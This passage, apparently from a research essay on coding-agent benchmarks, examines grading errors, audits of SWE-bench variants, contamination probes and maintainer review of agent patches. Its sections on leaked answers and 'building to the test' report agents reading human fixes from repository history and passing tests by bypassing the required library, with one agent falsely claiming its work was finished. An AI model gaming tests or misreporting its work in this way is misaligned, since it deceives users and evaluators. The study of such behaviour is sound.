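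Some of this variation is luck. Each of the top 30 submissions gained between 33 and 60 tasks from looser tests, with a standard deviation of 6.5 across submissions. If every submission had the same chance of a gain on each of the 93 tasks that received looser tests, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5. Agents therefore seem to differ in how often strict tests penalise them, but by less than the range suggests.

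The old and new rankings are fairly similar overall, although nearly all of these submissions change rank, one of them by ten places. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.87, where 1 means the order is unchanged.

Repairing Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, changed the ranking of agents even less. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks and fixed them. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the correlation between the rankings before and after the repair was 0.958. So grading errors can decide which of two systems with similar scores ranks higher, but they are much less likely to reverse a large gap.

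### Loosening, tightening or rewriting the description

Repairing a test is hard because a change meant to correct one kind of error can cause the other. Loosening tests can let wrong patches pass, and tightening them can make correct patches fail, as with the 53 sets of SWE-ABS tests that Yu, Cao and colleagues had to correct by hand.

In one of Aggarwal and Hu's examples, the issue was a request for Django's admin site to display a read-only JSON field as valid JSON. The original tests also cover a dictionary with a tuple as a key, which JSON cannot represent, and require the field to display it in Python's notation. The looser version of the tests drops this case, and all 20 regraded patches then passed. One of them follows the suggestion in the issue and crashes on such a dictionary. Someone could call the crash a bug, or say that it doesn't matter because the field could never store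 such a value.

Some tests need replacing altogether. The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes a Pro task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The project had mistakenly made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the tests expected the mistaken result. The value 3 is not in the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, so the operator should return true. The test requires false, so it rejects the correct behaviour and accepts the bug.

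Another approach is to leave the tests unchanged and add the missing requirement to the task description. This cannot make the tests accept more wrong patches, because they still accept the same ones. However, it doesn't fix weak tests, and the added text may give away part of the solution.

### Requiring an executed example for every error

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* to build SWE-Gym-Verified, which they released in November 2026. It is a corrected version of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents in which hidden tests determine whether an agent gets a reward. The team counted a suspected grading error only if they could reproduce it by running code.

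To find overly strict tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every check in the evaluation tests. If either model suspected that a check would reject a correct fix, each model's coding agent wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty if the tests rejected a fix that the model that wrote it considered reasonable. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, they also reviewed and debated each other's fixes, which cleared 171 of those tasks.

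Of the 2,001 tasks that the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had at least one check that rejected such a fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. Running the code proves that the tests reject a particular patch, but the claim that the patch is a reasonable reading of the issue is a language model's opinion.

The rule for wrong patches that pass was stricter. Both models had to label the patch incorrect, and one of their scripts had to give the same output with the original code and the reference patch but a different output with the agent's patch. Such a script shows that the agent's patch changed something it should have left alone. By this rule, 484 of 1,854 accepted patches (26.1%) were wrong. The rule misses incomplete fixes, and it leaves out another 172 patches that both models labeled incorrect. The patches came from a small, 9-billion-parameter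 model, so the 26.1% is weak evidence about the strongest agents.

Zhang and colleagues repaired strict tasks by adding requirements to the issue. A repair had to state what the tests check without revealing the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the whole audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. Another 471 tasks could not be repaired this way, most often because both models judged that no change to the issue could help, or because a test depended on a private name or internal module. The final set has 1,087 tasks, most of which needed no repair.

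On the successfully repaired tasks, the small model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. Its results did not change on unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again. On one repaired task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. An extra requirement can also work as a hint, so some of the improvement may not come from fairer grading.

Zhang and colleagues also tightened the tests on some tasks. They kept a new test only if the reference patch and every accepted patch they had not found to be wrong passed it. They could not add tests to 81 tasks with known wrong patches, most often because every accepted patch except the reference was wrong, which left no other correct patch to show whether a new test was too strict.

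Training results suggest that the audit removed real errors. Models trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on most of Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro than models trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the scores from the two sets of runs overlapped on each benchmark.

### Two repairs of SWE-bench Pro

A different group of researchers released SWE-Bench Pro Verified in 2026. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its developers started with 119 of Pro's 731 public tasks, all with problems that people had already reported, and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Many faults probably remain, because Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 201 of the 656 tasks outside those 75 as overspecified.

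*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a broader repair, in which Scale AI reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that run the tests and read their results. Some faults in these files were unrelated to how strict the tests were. For example, the old grader could not install the hidden tests if the agent had edited one of the same data files, and two models lost 44 runs as a result.

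The developers repaired task descriptions and almost never changed the tests. In one task, a program had to list installed macOS applications. The description implied that an unreadable one should appear as `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. Once the developers added an instruction to remove the extension, all five systems tested solved the task, which none had solved before. For each edited description, a second engineer wrote a solution without seeing the original task or the reference patch, and the developers kept the edit only if that solution passed. This check shows that one careful reader could write a passing solution from the new description, but not that every reasonable solution would pass.

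Because the developers kept the tests unchanged, they could do little about weak ones except remove the task. Of the 34 tasks whose main defect was insufficient tests, they discarded 33 and repaired one. In one discarded task, a new cache could store nothing and still pass the tests.

Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. False rejections can therefore lower its score by at most 0.6 points, so any larger error must come from wrong patches that pass. If 10% of the accepted patches were wrong, the true rate would be about 90%, even if every rejected patch were correct.

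### How reliable are the auditors?

Most of these repairs depend on language models to find the faults. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) introduces Task Verification Bench, which tests how well they find them. Park collected defects that benchmark developers had acknowledged in later versions, gave AI agents only the original tasks, and measured recall, the share of these defects that an agent finds.

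A common way to measure recall is to credit the agent whenever it flags a defective task, even if it does so for the wrong reason. A wrong reason doesn't help anyone repair the task. Park found that this method overstates recall by up to 54 percentage points compared with requiring the agent to name the right defect. Under the stricter method, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Codex harness found 35 to 60% of the defects in SWE-bench and two parts of Terminal-Bench.

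Aggarwal and Hu's 89% detection rate also counts any flag on a task known to be overspecified, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Their models checked for only one type of defect, so a wrong diagnosis is less likely, but a model could still have flagged the wrong requirement.

Auditors can also make systematic mistakes. Park found that when GPT-5.4 had access to the test harness, it tended to blame its own code for failures that the benchmark had caused. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that weaker models tended to make the opposite mistake when judging why other agents had failed. They blamed the task too often and made up plausible defences of the agent. An audit with such a model would overstate $r$. The best judge in that study, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running code, agreed with humans at a kappa of 0.833, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

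Human reviewers have overturned a substantial minority of automated findings. Scale AI's engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in its final round of audits, and 26 of the rejected flags were for alleged leaks of the solution in the description. Two of the researchers on SWE-Gym-Verified reviewed 45 flagged checks without knowing the verdicts. Both agreed that the issue and the code left the detail open in 33 cases (73%). They agreed in all 8 cases from tasks that the small model never solved, but in only 25 of the 37 from tasks that it sometimes solved. The true share of faulty tasks may therefore be lower than 55%.

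Judging patches seems to be harder than judging tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol largely agreed on which SWE-Gym tasks had overly strict checks (kappa 0.80), but agreed less on which accepted patches were wrong (kappa 0.50). Claude labeled 38% of the 1,854 patches incorrect and GPT labeled 59% of the same patches incorrect, so the estimate of $w$ would differ by about 21 percentage points depending on which model did the audit.

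## How far do remembered answers and shortcuts raise the score?

A perfect grader would still accept a correct patch that the agent remembered instead of working out. Accepting it is not a grading error, but the patch is poor evidence of how the agent would do on an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

An agent can pass without solving the problem as intended. It can recall the fix from training, find the answer in the issue text or the test environment, or write code that does little beyond what the tests check.

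### OpenAI's probe for remembered fixes

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI then built an automated probe to see how widespread the problem was.

For each task in Verified, GPT-5 questioned three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out these details. It could vary its questions, the other model's instructions and the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained, from "none" to "strong". For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI manually reviewed the strong examples it published.

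In one task, Django's username check wrongly accepted a name that ended in a line break. GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the task's identifier and asked for the patch. Gemini reproduced both changed lines of the reference patch, with the correct file and line numbers.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference patch for a Django login task, but GPT-5.2 put the new check too early in the function, where it would block logins that use an email address instead of a username. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced several lines of Astropy word for word, but the fix deletes those lines, so Claude could have learned them from any older copy of the project.

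OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training, but it did not publish how many tasks produced strong recall. Even a full count would not show how many points of a score come from memory, because a model may remember a fix that it could easily have worked out. GPT-5 also had the answers and repeatedly questioned the models to draw them out, which does not happen in an ordinary run. But a model may also have useful memories that 15 turns of questions fail to bring out.

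OpenAI ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro too. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

### When the tests require something the issue leaves out

Memory helps most on tasks with overspecified tests. The tests for django-14725 require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and its patch used the name.

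An equally skilled model that had never read about Django 4.1 would have to guess the name, so the test favors models that have seen the answer. Loosening the test would remove that advantage.

### Finding the file without seeing the code

Some researchers test for memorization by withholding information that the task requires. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue and the name of its repository and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of Verified tasks. No model exceeded 53% on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench, even though those repositories included projects as well known as NumPy and pandas.

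Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet for all the files that needed to change. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, an older collection, and 159 from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

| Issues | All files found, issue text only | At least one found, issue text only | At least one found, with a list of file paths |
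|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen the Verified tasks themselves. The gap between 65% on Verified and 12% on BeetleBox overstates the evidence for this, because fixes in BeetleBox seem to involve more files. When one correct file is enough, the scores are 73% and 43%. Given a list of file paths, Claude did slightly better on the January issues than on Verified. Much of its advantage on Verified may therefore come from knowing how Django and the other projects arrange their files, rather than from knowing the fixes.

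Neither study measured the resolved rate. An agent with access to the repository can search for the right file, so remembering where it is may save time without changing the result.

### Disguising the code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores fall when the code looks unfamiliar. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fix without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agents then worked on the altered projects in mini-SWE-agent.

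| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's score dropped the most, but its drop is not comparable with the others because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.

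Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, using 110 issues from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. But 110 tasks are too few to reliably detect a drop of the same proportion as on Verified, which would have meant only four or five fewer tasks solved.

Disguising a project also removes the advantage of ordinary expertise. A developer who knows Django well would be slower too if someone renamed everything in it, especially if a database query became a "ledger". The 6 to 11 points therefore measure the value of knowing the project, and only part of that may come from remembering particular fixes. The figure is still useful to a company with private code, which agents won't already know.

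### Removing tasks that a model has probably seen

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed suspect tasks without changing the code. They first had each model complete distinctive lines from a repository, to test whether the repository was in the model's training data. Every closed model they analysed appeared to have been trained on all of Verified's repositories. They then removed each task whose fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff.

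Depending on the model, this left 149 or 174 of the 500 tasks. The top ten leaderboard entries as of October 2025 scored 4.1 to 8.3 points lower on the remaining tasks. The first-ranked entry solved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the remaining 174 (74.7%).

Part of this drop has nothing to do with memory, because the remaining tasks are harder. Tasks with an estimated time of one to four hours make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of Verified. If the first-ranked entry had solved each difficulty level at its usual rate, its score on the 174 tasks would have been

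$$\frac{57 \times \frac{169}{194} + 91 \times \frac{205}{261} + 25 \times \frac{19}{42} + 1 \times \frac{1}{3}}{174} \approx 76.3\% .$$

Difficulty explains 2.5 of the 4.1 points, leaving 1.6 unexplained. The same adjustment leaves between 1.6 and 5.3 points unexplained for each of the ten entries, but the standard error of a score on 174 tasks is more than 3 points.

Wu and colleagues also report that contamination matters more on difficult tasks, where scores fell by over 20% in relative terms. The first-ranked entry fell from 19 of 42 tasks (45%) to 9 of 25 (36%), but two more successes among the 25 would have raised the lower score to 44%, nearly equal to the higher one.

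The method can also underestimate the effect. A fix that has since disappeared from a project may survive in older copies used to train the model, so the training data may contain fixes for some of the remaining tasks.

AI companies run similar screens on their own models. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had a Claude-based auditor estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. Removing the 8 to 15% of problems it flagged narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. But if both models remember the same fixes, both scores are too high while the lead stays the same. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out that when Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, it reported a score that included the flagged problems and did not identify them.

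### Newer issues, and why a lower score on them proves little

A model cannot have memorised the fix for an issue that arose after its training. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, the latter introduced in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), therefore keep collecting new issues. Contamination may explain why models often score lower on such benchmarks, but the lower scores alone don't prove it. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 20.23% on another dataset, Skywork-SWE, as a sign that SWE-bench may overestimate models.

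A lower score on a different benchmark may also reflect harder tasks, vaguer issues or stricter tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified and 17.27% of the new issues. It solved 35.6% of Verified when the code was disguised, so about 18 points of the almost 30-point gap remained after most of the familiar cues were removed. The same caution applies to GPT-5's much lower score on the private part of SWE-bench Pro. Low scores can also rise quickly, as they did on Pro's public set.

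It is better to compare the same models on older and newer issues from one source. *SWE-rebench* did this with issues from January and from March and April 2025, and only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the newer ones. Even then, one month's issues may happen to be harder than another's. A second model can correct for this if its training ended late enough for it to have seen both sets. If model A could have seen only the old issues and model B could have seen both, then

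$$\text{effect of exposure} \approx (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}}) .$$

Suppose model A scores 12 points lower on the new issues and model B scores 7 points lower. If the harder issues lower both models' scores equally, about 7 points of A's drop reflect difficulty and 5 reflect exposure.

The original SWE-bench study found that difficulty did not depend on an issue's date, and *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites this finding to argue that contamination has little effect. But the best model in the original study solved only about 45 tasks, too few to reveal much of a pattern, and it was far less capable than current models.

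According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a fixed benchmark makes scores comparable but gradually leaks into training data, while a constantly updated one is laborious to check by hand and unreliable if software builds it. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers instead wrote 100 new tasks whose solutions had never been public, and most of the tasks remain private.

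### Answers in the issue or the environment

Some issues include the solution. For this reason, Aleithan and colleagues excluded about a third of the accepted patches they checked, but they also counted solutions in the comments, which agents normally do not receive. An agent that follows a suggestion in the issue is doing what its user would want, even if the task then tests less skill.

Reading the finished fix in the test environment is harder to defend, because a developer working on an open issue would not have one. VentureBeat reports that the SWE-bench Pro environments included each project's full history, with the human solution in it, and that Datacurve found agents that had passed by reading it. According to AI Engineer's write-up of Shi's talk, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from the history in 25% of the runs examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The rate was about 1% for Gemini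 models, and Shi saw no such attempts by GPT models. These figures include attempts that may have failed, and the write-up does not give the number of runs, so the effect on the score cannot be calculated from them.

Precautions like Epoch AI's can prevent agents from looking up solutions, which is easier than preventing recall. *SWE Atlas* (2026) searched the agents' commands for attempts to look up solutions and recommends that future runs have no internet access.

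### Building to the tests

An agent can also produce what the tests check and omit what the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz studied this in *Building to the Test* (2026), using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent had to rebuild an existing data table in Angular, a different web framework, as a library that other programs could use. The researchers' 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a demo page built with the library.

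In some runs the agent had no access to the tests. In others it could run them and see which failed, but not read their code. Some of these agents were also warned to treat the tests as an aid, not the goal. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four table functions, such as sorting and column resizing, actually used the library.

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs that bypassed the library for at least one function |
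|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189 | 148–173 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, with the warning | 222 in every run | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 222 in every run | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

The agents that ran the tests passed nearly all of them, but many had put the working code in the demo page instead of the library. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet its final message listed library components as finished. In another run, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a properly connected library made 12 of the 29 fail.

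The zero in the first row is partly a result of the experiment's design. Agents without access to the tests didn't build a demo page, so the researchers wrote one and connected it to each agent's library. Still, all of these agents wrote real, though incomplete, libraries, while three of the runs with test access left at least one function out of the library.

This was one task with two models, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Agents on SWE-bench cannot run the evaluation tests, so they cannot work towards passing them in the same way, but incomplete patches can still pass when the tests are weak. The risk is greater in everyday use, where developers often give an agent a test suite and tell it to continue until everything passes.

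## Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

Maintainers can object to things in a patch that tests don't check. The code may be hard to follow, change more than the issue requires, ignore the project's conventions or cause problems elsewhere in the program. Maintainers have to look after the code for years, so they may refuse a patch even if it works.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ program. The task was to add a function `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to standard error, the usual channel for error messages, and to use it for every warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file,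 only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The grading criteria for this task treat the mistake as a reason not to merge.

### METR's review of 296 patches

In a study published in March 2026, METR paid four active maintainers to review patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and METR included the other 31, which had failed, as a small check for false rejections. The maintainers also reviewed 47 randomly chosen human reference patches. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

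Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood at the time of the issue. They could accept a patch or request changes. If they requested changes, they had to say whether the main problem was that the patch failed to resolve the issue, broke other code or was of poor quality. METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

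The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers have different requirements, and a project's standards may change. A model's raw acceptance rate can therefore understate the quality of its patches. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%, meaning its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones.

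After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected in both calculations. Let $s$ be the average test score and $m$ the average share of tasks with an accepted patch. The two gaps give

$$s - m = 34.9, \qquad s - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2 ,$$

so $s$ is about 58% and $m$ about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment. These averages imply a little over 40%.

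The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. With sampling error alone, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse. But dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers never accept a patch they should have refused. If they sometimes do, the adjusted score is too generous to the agents.

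METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there, so many of the rejected ones needed only minor changes. Agents did better on this measure too, but their acceptance was still 23.8 points below the test score before any adjustment, so objections to final details can't explain the whole gap.

| Measure | Test score minus acceptance, in points (standard error) | Yearly growth of that gap, in points (standard error) |
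|---|---|---|
| Accepted, adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Accepted, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| At least 80% of the way, unadjusted | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |
| Adjusted, only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

Test scores exceed maintainer acceptance in every row, but METR says there is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Across the five models together, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. It almost disappears without GPT-5, the only one of the five that did not lead the field when it came out, and it reverses for scikit-learn.

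### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60. Its acceptance rate was hardly higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, because on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote working code of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mostly in code quality.

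GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed on nearly the same number of tasks (61 and 63), but maintainers objected to the quality of GPT-5's code substantially more often than to that of Anthropic's models. A team comparing the two by resolved rate would not have seen this difference.

Poor quality was only one reason maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches did not resolve the issue or broke something else. Stricter tests can catch such false acceptances, so part of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions comes from these particular tests.

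METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can read the reviewer's comments and try again. If asked to rename a variable or follow the project's style, an agent might do it in a minute. METR also thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

The maintainers also had less information than they would in an ordinary review. Projects normally run tests and style checks automatically on every pull request, but METR could not keep these working on old versions of the code. The maintainers knew only that the patches had passed some tests. The study covered three of Verified's twelve projects, all the patches came from one harness, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and nobody has repeated the study with the models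 that now score above 95% on Verified.

### Acceptance in live projects

Agents now send many pull requests to real projects, and the acceptance rates look far higher than METR's. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports a rate of 85.8% for 20,993 pull requests by OpenAI's agent Codex.

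One reason for the difference is that authors can revise these pull requests. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, 54.9% of the pull requests that maintainers merged went in without further changes. These were 46% of all the pull requests, and more than a third of the total were merged only after revision.

The larger problem is selection. Every agent on Verified attempts the same 500 tasks, and every attempt counts. In a live project, a developer chooses which tasks to give the agent and may discard the result. Suppose an agent produces mergeable code in 40 of 100 attempts, and its user discards 50 of the 60 bad ones. The user submits the remaining 50 as pull requests, and the maintainers merge 40. The acceptance rate is 80%, although the agent succeeded only 40% of the time, because the user filtered out most of the bad attempts.

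Merge rates also vary with the type of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that maintainers merged 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine chores, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for speeding up a program. An agent that people use mostly for documentation will have a high merge rate even if it is bad at fixing bugs, and reviewers may also be less strict about documentation.

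Projects differ even more than types of work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 941 fixes for slow code and sorted them by how the project had treated agents' earlier pull requests:

| Share of earlier agent pull requests that the project had merged | Fixes | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40% | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40 and 90% | 521 | 57% |
| Over 90% | 255 | 84% |

Acceptance thus differs by about 50 points according to a project's record with agents. Projects with higher acceptance may give agents more suitable work, have instructions that help them, or have more lenient reviewers. The data can't separate these possibilities, and any of them would distort a comparison between two agents that people use in different projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people do use agents in different kinds of projects. Claude had the highest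 acceptance rate, although people mainly used it in larger and more complex repositories, while Codex and GitHub's Copilot worked across a wider range of projects.

Acceptance rates for the same agent differ between studies. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45% for Copilot and 83% for Codex, while *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports 68.0% and 77.9%. Codex leads Copilot by 38 percentage points in the first study and about 10 in the second. Copilot's pull requests also received an average of 4.94 reviews each, compared with 1.39 for Codex's, which could mean that Copilot's pull requests were worse, that its tasks were harder or that its projects review more.

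Agents do worse than people when the two are compared within the same projects, which is a fairer comparison. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies that do this. In one, popular repositories accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. In the other, a later version of the work on Claude Code, projects merged the agent's pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote themselves. The second study controls for differences between developers as well as projects, though developers may still keep some kinds of task for themselves.

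A rejection in a live project often has little to do with the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which draws on more than 33,000 pull requests from five agents, notes earlier findings that acceptance depends on the contributor's reputation as well as on technical correctness. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, researchers who read rejected agent pull requests by hand found that most went unmerged because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* describes an older study of 350 unmerged pull requests from human contributors, which attributed the rejections more to poor coordination and communication than to faulty code.

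Live acceptance rates help show whether a team gets usable work out of an agent. They are a worse measure of the agent alone than METR's experiment, which fixed the tasks, hid who wrote each patch and sent every passing patch to review.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a score

METR's method takes a lot of work, because maintainers have to read every new patch. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, has maintainers write down their standards once, so that software can apply them to any number of patches. Lu and colleagues released the first version in June 2026, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent also gets the project's general rules for tests and style. It has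 to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

The graders check more than whether the program works:

| What they check | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the patch on complex tasks |
| Existing functions, build and style | Commands such as the project's own checks, which must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code |
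| Scope | Limits on which files the patch changes and how much it adds, sometimes with a model's check of where the edits are |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a criterion that the maintainer wrote |

The adapted tests are meant to prevent false rejections. In the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`, for instance, such a tool could change the import to the name the agent chose and then run the test as usual. As with any looser test, the risk is that the model may remove a requirement that mattered. The check on the agent's own tests is also easy to pass, because a test that calls a new function will always fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test checks nothing of interest.

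For each criterion, the maintainer decides how much weight it carries and whether it is a blocker, meaning a fault that would stop a merge. Let $B$ be the blockers, and let $c_j(p)$ equal 1 if patch $p$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. With weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, the score is

$$s(p) = \prod_{j \in B} c_j(p) \times \sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(p) .$$

The product on the left works like SWE-bench's pass rule, except that a blocker can be about scope or design as well as behaviour. A patch that fails one blocker gets 0 regardless of the rest, while a patch that passes every blocker and misses only a readability criterion worth a tenth of the total gets 90%.

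Claude Opus 4.8's `LOG_WARNING()` patch missed a blocker, so it scores zero, though a maintainer would probably leave a comment and merge the corrected version the same day. FrontierCode and METR's study share this limitation, since both grade a first draft as if it were final.

Each task's developers tested their grading by writing deliberately poor solutions, to see whether any would pass, and correct but unusual ones, to see whether any would fail. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores came out in the right order. Cognition's researchers then reviewed every task.

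Lu and colleagues say that this produced 81% fewer grading errors, but they describe the figure in two ways. In one place it is the reduction in false positives (wrong patches that pass) compared with SWE-bench Pro. In another it covers all misclassifications, compared with "other leading benchmarks". The only method they give is an analysis of agents' trajectories, and they don't say how many they examined or who decided which verdicts were wrong. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Forty hours of work per task plausibly removes many errors, but the 81% figure deserves little weight. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on a later revision, Epoch AI labels that benchmark "Not enough info".

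### Results on FrontierCode 2.0

In October 2026 Cognition replaced the benchmark with a harder one, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The tasks come from 55% more repositories, with 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the description reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Such a requirement would count as overspecified if no careful developer could infer it, so the benchmark depends heavily on the maintainers' sense of what is obvious.

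Because the tasks and the blockers both changed, scores on 2.0 are not comparable with those on earlier versions. The results at launch, with each model at its best level of reasoning effort, were:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
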